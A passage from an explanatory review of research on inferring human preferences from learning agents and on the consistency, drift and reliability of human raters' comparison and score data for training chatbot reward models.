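In the grid, a learner could reveal more than an expert if both made noisy choices, but the expert revealed more when choices were precise. In small random environments with 16 candidate rewards, each attempt by a learner carried less information than one by an expert, but 200 attempts together carried more. Giles and Chan attribute this to the variety of the evidence. An expert repeats nearly the same good behaviour, while a learner reacts to many outcomes, including bad ones that an expert would avoid.

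They also built an environment in which four different rewards lead to exactly the same expert behaviour. An observer could not tell these rewards apart by watching an expert, but could by watching how a learner's behaviour changed. When the learner's choices were fairly precise, the observer became almost certain of the true reward.

Other departures from ideal choice can have the same effect. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a driver who plans well merges behind another car whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver reveals her preference, because she starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. The benefit depends on using the right model of the driver. An observer who treats systematic errors as random noise can end up with conclusions worse than their starting guess.

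### What can an observer guarantee?

Simulations show that inferring a learner's preferences can work in particular environments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can be sure of without knowing exactly how the learner learns. In each round, the learner takes an action and receives its reward. The observer sees only the action and predicts the reward function R\*. They make one of two assumptions about the learner.

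A no-regret learner loses less and less per round compared with always taking the best action a\*:

Σ [R\*(a\*) − R\*(a_t)] ≤ f(T), where f(T)/T goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows

If f(T) is the square root of T, for example, the average loss is at most 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The assumption covers many strategies because it doesn't restrict how the learner reaches this result.

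A Boltzmann learner is a person who keeps an estimate R̂_t of the reward and picks action a with probability proportional to e^(βR̂_t(a)). Her estimate must improve quickly enough that its largest error at each step, summed over T steps, grows more slowly than T. With two options, her choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to what she currently believes, where a higher β means she more reliably picks the option she thinks is better. The Boltzmann learner is therefore the assumption closest to comparison answers.

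Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways, from the least demanding to the most:

| What the prediction has to get right | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action, or one nearly as good | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often a noisy chooser with this reward would pick each action | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

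#### Finding the best action

The guarantee for a no-regret learner has a simple proof. In each round, the observer predicts that whatever the learner did in the previous round is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Anyone who followed these predictions would copy the learner one round late. With rewards between 0 and 1, the copier loses at most 1 in the first round and then exactly what the learner lost a round earlier, so the copier's total loss is at most 1 + f(T). If the learner's average loss goes to zero, so does the observer's.

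The observer has learned almost nothing about what the person wants, however. The prediction that all other actions are worth 0 is arbitrary.

#### Why the full reward stays hidden

Suppose a learner takes action A in every round. She has no regret if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, or if both are worth one half. Because her behaviour is the same in both cases, any prediction of the actions' values must be off by at least a quarter for some action in at least one case. More rounds bring no new evidence, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

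This learner is an extreme case, because she never tries anything else and would do badly if B were better. But requiring her to do well under every possible reward doesn't remove the problem. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people who try the options at random for a fixed period and then stick with the one that had the best average. If that period grows more slowly than the total number of rounds (for example, about 100 rounds out of 1,000), their average regret goes to zero as the total grows, whatever the rewards are. Their choices during the trial period look the same for every reward, so the record shows only which option had the best average.

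#### Why a Boltzmann learner reveals more

A Boltzmann learner never entirely stops picking worse options, and how often she picks them indicates how much worse they are. The observer in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof counts the share p(a) of past picks that went to each action and sets

R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) log [p(A) / p(B)]

With two options and β = 1, this is the pooled fit. If a person is still learning what she likes, ignoring the dates of her answers eventually gives the right result, provided her estimates converge fast enough. Suppose A's true lead over B is 1, but for her first 30 answers she thinks B leads by 1. The pooled fit estimates A's lead as 0.37 after 100 answers, 0.93 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. Someone whose taste really changed after 30 answers would produce the same record, and the fit would approach her new reward in the same way.

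If the learner's total error grows like the square root of T, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. A hundred times as many rounds therefore cut the average error about tenfold. The result has limits:

- It only counts errors from the time when the learner has tried every action at least once, which could take very long with many actions.
- It weakens in inverse proportion to how often she picks her least favourite action.
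- The observer has to know β. If the observer assumes 1 and the true value is 2, every reward difference comes out twice as large as it should.

If the prediction for every action is off by at most e, then the predicted favourite is also at most 2e worse than the true one. The open conjectures in the table therefore concern better bounds.

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β reveals her reward, but she also keeps making mistakes. If A leads by 1 and β = 1, she picks B 27% of the time even after she has learned everything. Under the other assumption, she stops making mistakes that lose reward, but her choices then hide most of what her reward is.

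### Knowing the favourite is not knowing the reward

Two regulars at a restaurant might both order the curry every night. The first values the curry at 10, the noodles at 9 and the soup at 0, while the second values them at 10, 1 and 0. One evening the curry may have run out. An assistant ordering ahead can either ask for the curry, with a 60% chance of getting it and a 40% chance that the diner gets nothing, or order the noodles, which are certain to be available. Asking for the curry is worth 6 to both diners, so the assistant should order the noodles for the first, who values them at 9, and ask for the curry for the second, who values the noodles at only 1.

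Both diners rank curry above noodles above soup, so an assistant that knows only their rankings can't tell them apart. Guo and colleagues note that an observer can rank options just by counting how often the learner picks each one, but needs more than those counts to work out the sizes of the differences between options. These sizes matter whenever circumstances change, which is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a new environment.

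An observer who knows the learner's method can work out how much worse one option is than another. Guo and colleagues study a learner who tries all the options in turn and drops one as soon as its average is clearly worse than the best. The closer an option is to the best, the longer this takes. In a run of 10,000 rounds, their formula implies that an option she drops after about 295 tries was worse by 0.5, and one she drops after about 1,180 tries was worse by 0.25. Even an observer who doesn't know exactly how cautious she is can tell from the timing that the first gap is twice as large as the second.

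They also prove that, for any learner and any method of inference, the error can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times she tries the option. A person who quickly stops choosing bad options therefore gives the observer little evidence about how bad those options are.

Comparison answers have an advantage here because a developer can ask the two diners to choose between noodles and soup, even though neither would order either dish. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the second diner would pick the noodles 73% of the time and the first nearly always. Measuring a very large difference would still take many answers, and their accuracy depends on how well the diners know dishes they have stopped eating.

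In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to infer the learner's current beliefs about the reward, not the true reward. Her choices depend on her beliefs, so without further information her choices can reveal only those beliefs. Inference works while she is exploring but fails as she settles on one option. By the logistic formula, someone who picks A 99% of the time believes it is better by 4.6, and someone who picks it 99.9% of the time believes it is better by 6.9. An observer would need hundreds of picks to tell these two cases apart. In one of their simulations, the learner made between 500 and 2,000 picks before updating her beliefs, so that the observer could measure how often she picked each option. Few people would make that many choices without learning anything along the way.

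### Comparison answers from a learner

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the situation most like a rater's. A recommendation system offers a user two items. She picks the one she expects to like better, experiences it and updates her estimate of her own taste. The system sees only which item she picked.

Her estimates of what she will like are good for items similar to those she has tried and poor for the rest. If she wrongly expects to dislike documentaries, she keeps turning them down and never finds out that she was wrong. Her answers then give the system consistent evidence that she dislikes documentaries, and collecting more answers of the same kind only reinforces the mistake.

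Yao and colleagues design a system that checks how much the user knows before it relies on her answer. It keeps a region of possible tastes and looks for a comparison between items that would cut the region roughly in half. If the user has enough experience with such items, the system asks her to compare them and discards the tastes that don't fit her answer. Otherwise, it first recommends unfamiliar kinds of items. It starts recommending what it estimates she likes best only after this learning period.

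How well this works depends on how fast she learns. The bound on the system's total regret grows like T^(1/2 + γ) over T rounds, where γ is 0 for a very efficient learner and larger for a slower one. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls 10-fold at γ = 0 but only about 3-fold at γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5, her estimates may never converge, and the bound no longer guarantees that average regret will fall. The proof also assumes that a fixed list of numbers describes her taste and that the system can offer items of every kind.

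Less detailed feedback makes the task harder. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021), the system sees only whether the user accepts or rejects each recommendation, and she rejects one only when she is confident that something else is better. Reducing the system's chance of error from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many recommendations, compared with about twice as many if the system saw her actual rewards.

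This suggests that developers who collect comparison answers should record what each rater has experienced as well as what she picked. An answer about documentaries from someone who has watched twenty deserves a different weight from an answer by someone who has watched none.

### Do people learn like the simulations?

The experiments above used simulated people, mainly because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan explain that asking people what it is doesn't solve the problem. If an experimenter is wrong about how people report their preferences, the same error can affect both the inferred reward and the answer used to check it.

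The existing methods also require detailed knowledge of the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes that the observer knows the learning rate. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people randomise their choices, which their estimators don't allow for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner is unrealistic in another way, because it ends up estimating every reward perfectly. Hoeffler and Ariely's students, by contrast, were still inconsistent after some practice.

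A 2013 bandit experiment cited by Yao and colleagues gives some support to the general picture. People in it kept track of how confident they were about each option and dropped the worse ones. Researchers have used the upper credible limit strategy from the assistant experiment as a model of human choice. In that experiment, the learner using this strategy was the only one that still benefited from an assistant that ignored learning, gaining 1.28 compared with 2.43 from the right assistant. So ignoring learning may do less harm with real people than the other four simulations suggest. But ignoring learning also made the observer's estimates of this learner's rewards worse than the starting guess, so an assistant can help a person choose while misjudging what she values.

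A more basic problem is that the person may have no fixed reward to learn about. Suppose a viewer picks more and more sports videos. A learning model implies that she liked sport from the start and gradually noticed, while the mere-exposure model implies that the videos created the liking. Giles and Chan's algorithm can't distinguish between these explanations, because every candidate on its list is a fixed reward. The candidates' probabilities always add up to one, so some fixed reward will get the highest probability even if none is right.

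Experimenters could avoid part of the difficulty by paying people a set amount for each option, as in a real bandit game. They would then know the reward and could check whether an observer recovers it from people's choices. But people can see how much a payment is, whereas they may not even know whether they like a new experience, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found. A new experience therefore doesn't always provide the clear reward signal that all of these learning models require.

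## What happens when the same people are asked again

Someone whose preferences never change will still answer some questions differently the second time. Suppose she picks the reply she likes better 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.39 in the Bradley-Terry model. If she sees the same question twice and doesn't remember her first answer, she picks her favourite both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the other reply both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Her test-retest agreement, the share of questions she answers the same way both times, is therefore 68%.

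For a person who picks her favourite with probability p, the formula is

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person independently picks the same option with probability p each time she is asked, her two answers agree 82% of the time when p is 90%, 58% when p is 70%, and 50% when she has no preference. A fixed reward is compatible with any agreement rate between 50% and 100%, so a single figure in that range doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed.

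A real change in preference lowers agreement further, but not by much unless the change is large. If a person's probability of picking reply A moves from p₁ to p₂, her agreement between the two dates is lower than her average agreement within each date by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². A move from 80% to 70% lowers agreement by one percentage point. The drinker who switched from lager to stout went from picking lager 88% of the time to 27%, so her answers would agree about 70% of the time within a period and 32% between periods. To detect a smaller drift, a researcher has to compare agreement over short and long gaps, or check whether the answers moved in one direction.

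### Three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, examines whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them. In the main study, 87 participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on the participant's personal memories and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%), which is what the person with the fixed reward would do.

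The exact match is a coincidence. With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the answers came from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same". All 75 first answers expressed a preference, so a tie the second time counted as a disagreement. Ties made up 18% of answers in the main study. If people with fixed rewards declared a tie that often, they would need to pick their favourite in 91% of the remaining cases to reach 68% agreement. Noise alone can account for the result, with or without ties.

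Noise also explains why participants repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. Participants who had first called a reply "much better" chose the same side again in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Ignoring ties, these rates are what we would expect if people picked their favourite 85% and 71% of the time, which corresponds to reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9.

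The researchers tested their reward model only on the stronger preferences. They describe its accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%, but a model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement because a person's second answer is also noisy. A model that always predicted the option each person usually chooses would be right about 85% of the time. The reward model therefore probably had more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

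Agreement can be much higher where questions have right answers. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and encountered the same stock phrases again weeks or months later. The expert gave a word the same part of speech again in 99.3% of cases. Someone who has forgotten an earlier label can work it out again from the grammar, but a user has no comparable way to recover which of two chatbot replies she preferred. The expert treats the 99.3% figure as an upper bound, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

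### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues collected enough repeated answers to look for change over time. They recruited 1,410 people for five online sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, their time on the waiting list, their number of dependent children and their past violent crimes. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions; only 132 completed all five.

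Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest the features split four against four. Keswani and colleagues counted how often each person departed from their more common answer. On average, people did so between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when a comparison involved more trade-offs.

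Someone with a departure rate of 20% picks their favourite answer 80% of the time, so two of their answers to the same question will agree only 68% of the time. At a departure rate of 6%, they will agree 89% of the time. Because a person's more common answer is worked out from the answers themselves, someone who answers six times by flipping a coin will depart from it in only 34% of cases on average, not 50%.

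People changed their answers more often when a comparison was difficult, when they weighed many features, and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise. But a fixed reward with noise would also produce the result about difficulty. They call a comparison difficult when the two patients' fitted Bradley-Terry rewards are close, and in that model, close rewards make answers more changeable. With reward differences of 2.75 and 1.39, people would depart from their usual answer 6% and 20% of the time, even if what they want stayed the same.

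The design allows a better test, because each repeated comparison appears twice within a session as well as across sessions. A researcher could subtract the rate of agreement across sessions from the rate within a session, and the difference would mostly reflect changes in preferences. Keswani and colleagues report only a measure that combines the two rates, but they have published their data, so someone else could do the calculation.

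#### Changes in what people weigh

They also looked for changes in the importance people gave to each feature. They fitted a model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random comparisons. Two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed. If the noise is steady, the disagreement shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, but it did. The correlation between agreement and elapsed time was −0.12, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance alone. People who stayed for more sessions supplied more of the long gaps, so differences between them and those who dropped out might explain part of the correlation.

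Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of each measure:

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
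| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used the most features and kept changing the weights |

About three-quarters of the participants were either stable on both measures or unstable on both. This is unsurprising, because noisy answers also produce noisy models. The evidence that the last group kept changing its weights has a similar weakness. The measure sums the squared changes between consecutive sessions, so it can only increase, and errors in estimating the weights also increase it.

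### Does prediction get worse with time?

Next, Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict people's choices. The one closest to RLHF was a Bradley-Terry model in which a neural network scored each patient. They trained a separate network for each participant and tested it on a random fifth of that person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was only 5 points, but it made more errors for every group than the individual networks did.

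The 16-point gap could have arisen without the less stable people changing their minds. Suppose two people have fixed preferences, but one picks her favourite 96% of the time and the other picks his 80% of the time. Even a model with their exact rewards will mispredict 4% of her choices and 20% of his, which is also a gap of 16 points. The researchers had grouped people by how inconsistent they were, so some gap was almost inevitable. Because they chose the test answers at random from all sessions, the test didn't measure whether early answers predict later ones.

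Error that rises with time since training is better evidence of changing preferences. If a person's reward is fixed and her answers are equally noisy throughout, a model trained on session 1 should predict session 5 as well as it predicts session 2. If her reward drifts, the model's predictions should get gradually worse. Keswani and colleagues therefore trained networks on one session at a time and measured their errors on successive batches of ten later choices. For the least stable group, error rose significantly after training on session 1, 3 or 4. The increase after training on session 2 was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

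The increase in error was small compared with the differences between people. For networks trained on session 1, the regression coefficients imply that error rose between the first batch and the last by about 4 percentage points in the least stable group and about 2 points in the most stable group, if the regression uses natural logarithms. But in the first batch, the least stable group's error was already more than 10 points higher than the most stable group's. Steady noise could produce that initial gap, while drift would produce the later rise. The regression treats each batch as independent, although every person contributed many, so its p-values make the rise look more certain than it is.

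Error would also rise if people's later answers were noisier. In that case, networks trained on later sessions should do badly from the start, because their training and test answers would both be noisy. In the least stable group, early error was no higher for networks trained on session 4 than for those trained on session 1, which counts against this explanation. But the comparison is imperfect because only the 132 people who completed session 5 could contribute to the later figure, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Training networks on the last session and predicting earlier answers would provide a further check. The earliest answers should be the hardest to predict if preferences had drifted, but the easiest if people had become tired.

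### Fatigue or maturing judgement

Suppose a participant begins by balancing years of life gained against waiting time and dependent children. By the fourth session, she considers only years of life gained. She gives the kidney to a patient who would gain 15 years rather than to one who would gain 10, even if the second has three children and has waited much longer.

The 196 people whose repeated answers were stable tended to simplify in this way. Keswani and colleagues give two possible reasons. People may get tired and check only the features that matter most to them, in which case a developer might prefer the answers they gave while still considering everything. The later answers would be the better guide if people instead start with a complicated rule and find out through practice what they care about, as in Hoeffler and Ariely's account of constructed preferences.

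People's choices can't show which of these explanations is right, because both predict that people will use fewer features and answer more consistently. A tired person who looks at only one number can be extremely consistent. High retest agreement therefore shows that a person is applying a stable rule, but not that she would endorse it after careful thought.

Participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the two groups with stable answers, these ratings differed most from the weights fitted to their choices, because people said they used more features than their choices suggested (p = 0.05). They may still have cared about features they had stopped checking, which would suggest fatigue. But people may also be poor judges of how they decide. When participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words, the groups did not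 differ significantly.

Developers face a similar decision about people whose answers are unstable. These people might not have settled views yet, in which case a developer should show them more cases and wait. Or they might want to consider each case in full because so much is at stake. The developer could then use their current answers and point out the contradictions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons along with their choices.

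In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identify techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after their main work, and the researchers measure how much each person's labels changed and how far the annotators agree with one another. This design could help distinguish learning from fatigue, because people whose labels converge have more likely learned the task than tired of it. Convergence is less useful for judging who should receive a kidney, because two people can both think carefully and still disagree. Repeating the questions after a long rest would be more informative there, since fatigue should fade and a considered judgement should last.

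The kidney study covered less than two weeks, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods, but their data can't show how large.

### When people give different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Both use scales that run up to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

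As with comparisons, random variation produces some of these differences. If a person's scores vary around a fixed value with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the two scores in a pair will differ by 15 points or more roughly a fifth of the time. A standard deviation of 11.5 points would give the rate in PluriHarms.

The rates also depend on which pairs the researchers count. When they searched a wider pool of PRISM scores with the same threshold for similarity, 54.9% of pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, nobody scored the same prompt twice. The 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs the prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. For the three pairs they considered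 equivalent, 16.7% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

None of these figures measures how often people change their answer when comparing two replies. Suppose someone scores two replies 80 and 60 on Monday, then 55 and 35 on Friday. Both scores fell by 25 points, so both count as inconsistent, yet she would pick the same reply on both days. If her scores went from 52 and 50 to 50 and 52, neither would count as inconsistent, but her pick would change.

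#### Forty-four identical repeats

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 inconsistent cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt from the same chatbot. The differences averaged 35 points. They sorted the cases by hand:

| Classification | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| No underlying preference | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine greeting |
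| Constructed preference | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model |
| Mistake in doing the task | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion |

A change of taste doesn't easily explain the scores for the greeting. But the classification depends heavily on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the first category because they couldn't think of a preference that would produce the scores. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that having no preference can look the same as having a very unstable one.

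The scheme also has no category for someone who learned something between the two scores, or whose taste changed. So although the researchers judged only one case to be a real but unsettled preference, this doesn't mean that real change is rare. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how common each category is among all answers.

#### Filtering the raters

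Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers use. They measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, where a prompt counts as harmful if most of the panel scores it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

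This measure of inconsistency compares a person's scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Someone who gives 20 to mild prompts about self-harm and 90 to dangerous ones can look less consistent than someone who gives 95 to them all, though she may just be making finer distinctions. Strict raters are more likely to give uniformly high scores, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from how consistency is measured.

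It is also unclear how the researchers arrived at 18.6%. In their detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 prompts with only the more consistent raters and for 11 with only the less consistent ones. The experiment shows that harm verdicts depend on who is on a small panel, but it is weaker evidence that people without stable preferences are making the verdicts too lenient.

### Could a better noise model solve the problem?

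Statisticians can already extend the Bradley-Terry model to give each rater a separate noise level, so that people who often contradict themselves influence the learned reward less. They can also allow for questions that everyone finds hard. Someone might therefore accept the evidence that people answer inconsistently and still see no need to distinguish between kinds of answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of answer call for different remedies. A developer should discard a score from someone with no preference, reword a question that people misunderstand, and keep a real disagreement. They add that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise models don't account for. The claim about leniency relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency, but the case of a changing preference supports the claim about remedies. The drinker who moved from lager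 to stout had a clear preference in both periods. If a developer gives each rater a noise level but ignores the dates of the answers, she looks inconsistent and the model gives her answers little weight.

A model can account for both noise in people's answers and the dates they gave them, but the developer still has to decide which changes to treat as noise. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue that developers need to know why people's answers changed in order to choose between the existing remedies.

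### Is current practice good enough?

A developer who only wants to know what people prefer on average may not need each person to answer consistently. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collects preferences about advertising in chatbot replies. Its researchers repeatedly split the answers into two random halves and estimated the average preferences from each. The two sets of estimates agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.975 out of 1 for labelled adverts and 0.966 for unlabelled ones. Individual errors largely cancel out in averages like these.

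Ghafouri and colleagues answer that averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Splitting the data at random doesn't reveal such errors either, because both halves contain them. A random split misses drift for the same reason. If a developer randomly halves the record of the drinker who changed from lager to stout, lager comes out ahead in both halves, as it did in the pooled fit. Splitting the record by date would expose the change. Averages also help less when a system has to serve one person, as the higher error rates of the pooled GPT-2 model in the kidney study suggest.

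Still, Ghafouri and colleagues accept they don't know how common these problems are in the data companies use, or how much they affect finished systems. They also haven't tested whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. Current practice may be good enough for many purposes.

They suggest repeating at least 5% of the questions, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. To judge individual raters, they recommend 15 to 20 repeats each, though that is enough to identify only extreme cases. With 20 repeats, a rater who answers at random has about a 6% chance of agreeing with herself at least 14 times, and a rater with a fixed reward and an expected agreement of 68% has about a 7% chance of doing so 10 times or fewer. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it can come from a person who likes two replies equally well or from one who has no opinion about either.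 Repeated questions are more useful for measuring a whole group, especially if the developer varies the time between repeats.

### Auditing raters' state of mind

Strain shared by many raters could push their answers in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how this could affect a learned reward if, as they suspect, distressing material makes raters favour intense emotional validation. Suppose 20% of answers come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating reply. If raters would otherwise split evenly, 53% of all answers favour that reply, and the fitted reward scores it 0.12 higher than the alternative. With β = 0.1, training multiplies its odds by about 3.3. The 20% and the 15 points are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

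Shared working conditions would also make the estimate of the shift much less precise, even though the average shift would stay at 3 points. If raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between answers within a group is 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions. The most direct is that raters prefer unconditional validation more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records of who rated what and when, which companies keep private. The other four predictions are about how finished chatbots behave. For example, if strained raters shaped the reward, strong validation should appear mainly in replies to people in distress, whereas training for general warmth should affect all kinds of replies.

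Their audit can test this second kind of prediction from the outside. It gives a chatbot 200 prompts, 50 each for trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five replies to each prompt. Software then measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and how much validation it contains relative to advice.

The planned pilot would apply these measurements to three successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly available language model. It would check whether the measurements are reliable and whether they differ between kinds of prompt and stages of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the pilot can't show whether raters' states caused any difference. GPT-4o, another AI model, rated the comparisons newly generated to train Tulu 3, so human fatigue could have affected those ratings only indirectly. Even in a chatbot trained on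 human answers, the same pattern could arise because the company wanted a warm style.

Testing the hypothesis requires evidence from raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, not from people comparing chatbot replies. A researcher could give raters the same comparisons before a block of distressing material, immediately afterwards and again after a rest. If strain changes their answers, the shift should appear after the distressing block and fade with rest. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose controlled studies comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which they say would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

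## How judgements change after people act on an AI's answer

People who answer the same question twice have usually learned little about the options in between, but chatbot users often learn more because they cook the recipe or buy the television it recommended. *Tailored to you*, a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. A rating given when someone has just read a reply can't reflect what they learn by following it.

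A lower rating after a user acts on a reply can mean that she has learned something about the reply or that what she wants has changed. Suppose her rating is the average of two scores out of 5, one for accuracy and one for warmth. She gives a reply 5 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, so she rates it 4. After acting on it, she finds a mistake and lowers the accuracy score to 3, so her rating falls to 3. She has new information about the reply, but she still wants the same things from it.

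Another user knows from the start that a reply deserves 3 for accuracy and 5 for warmth, and he also rates it 4. A week later he has stopped caring about warmth, so he rates it 3. His rating changed because he has a new view of what makes a reply good, not because he learned anything new about the reply.

Write w for the weights a person gives to each quality and x for the scores, with a prime for their later values. Then

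later rating − first rating = w·(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)·x′

The first term is the effect of new information, and the second is the effect of a new view. A fixed reward can describe the first user, but her early rating misstated that reward. The second user's early rating was right when he gave it, but his preferences then drifted. The two ratings alone give only the sum of the terms, which is −1 for both users.

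### Ratings two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected initial and later ratings during everyday use. Their browser extension, BITE, detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on nine topics, such as shopping, travel and homework. A pop-up asks the user to rate the reply on five-point scales. The extension then checks emails the user opens in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic, and more than half of all the distinct words in the two texts appear in both, a second pop-up shows the old reply and asks whether the user would now rate it differently. A booking confirmation might trigger this after a conversation about a trip.

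Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework, and 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
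| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

People's ratings became less favourable on every quality. If the ratings had only varied at random, about as many would have become more favourable as less.

In interviews, some participants described learning that a reply was worse than they had first thought. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than she expected, although BITE had not recorded that conversation. In contrast, one participant raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading research papers on the same school project.

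The woman with the recipe also gave a different kind of reason. Answering the surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she concluded that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". She had learned something about the chatbot, but she may also have begun to value praise less.

The statistical evidence is weak. With five independent tests and no real changes, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 is about 23%, and a standard correction for five tests would require a p-value below .01. The agreement between the five qualities is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same eight people rated the same replies on all of them.

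Several ratings from one person are not independent evidence either. If they were, 29 falls in clarity and no rises would give a p-value of about four in a billion. The reported p-value is .068, which a common approximate version of the test gives when four people all move in the same direction. So the researchers seem to have compared people rather than conversations. This is the safer choice, but it leaves at most eight data points.

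The method of asking may also have caused some of the changes. The second pop-up invited people to reconsider. They also filled in a daily diary and could earn bonuses for regular check-ins and substantial written answers. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts could make people more critical. They treat a matching email only as a sign that something relevant may have happened, since it doesn't show that the person followed the advice.

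A control group could separate some of these effects. The extension could ask for second ratings at random times, including for replies that nobody had used. Researchers could also show new raters the original reply and the facts its user later discovered. If the new raters' scores matched the user's second rating, new information would be enough to explain the change.

### Training on hindsight

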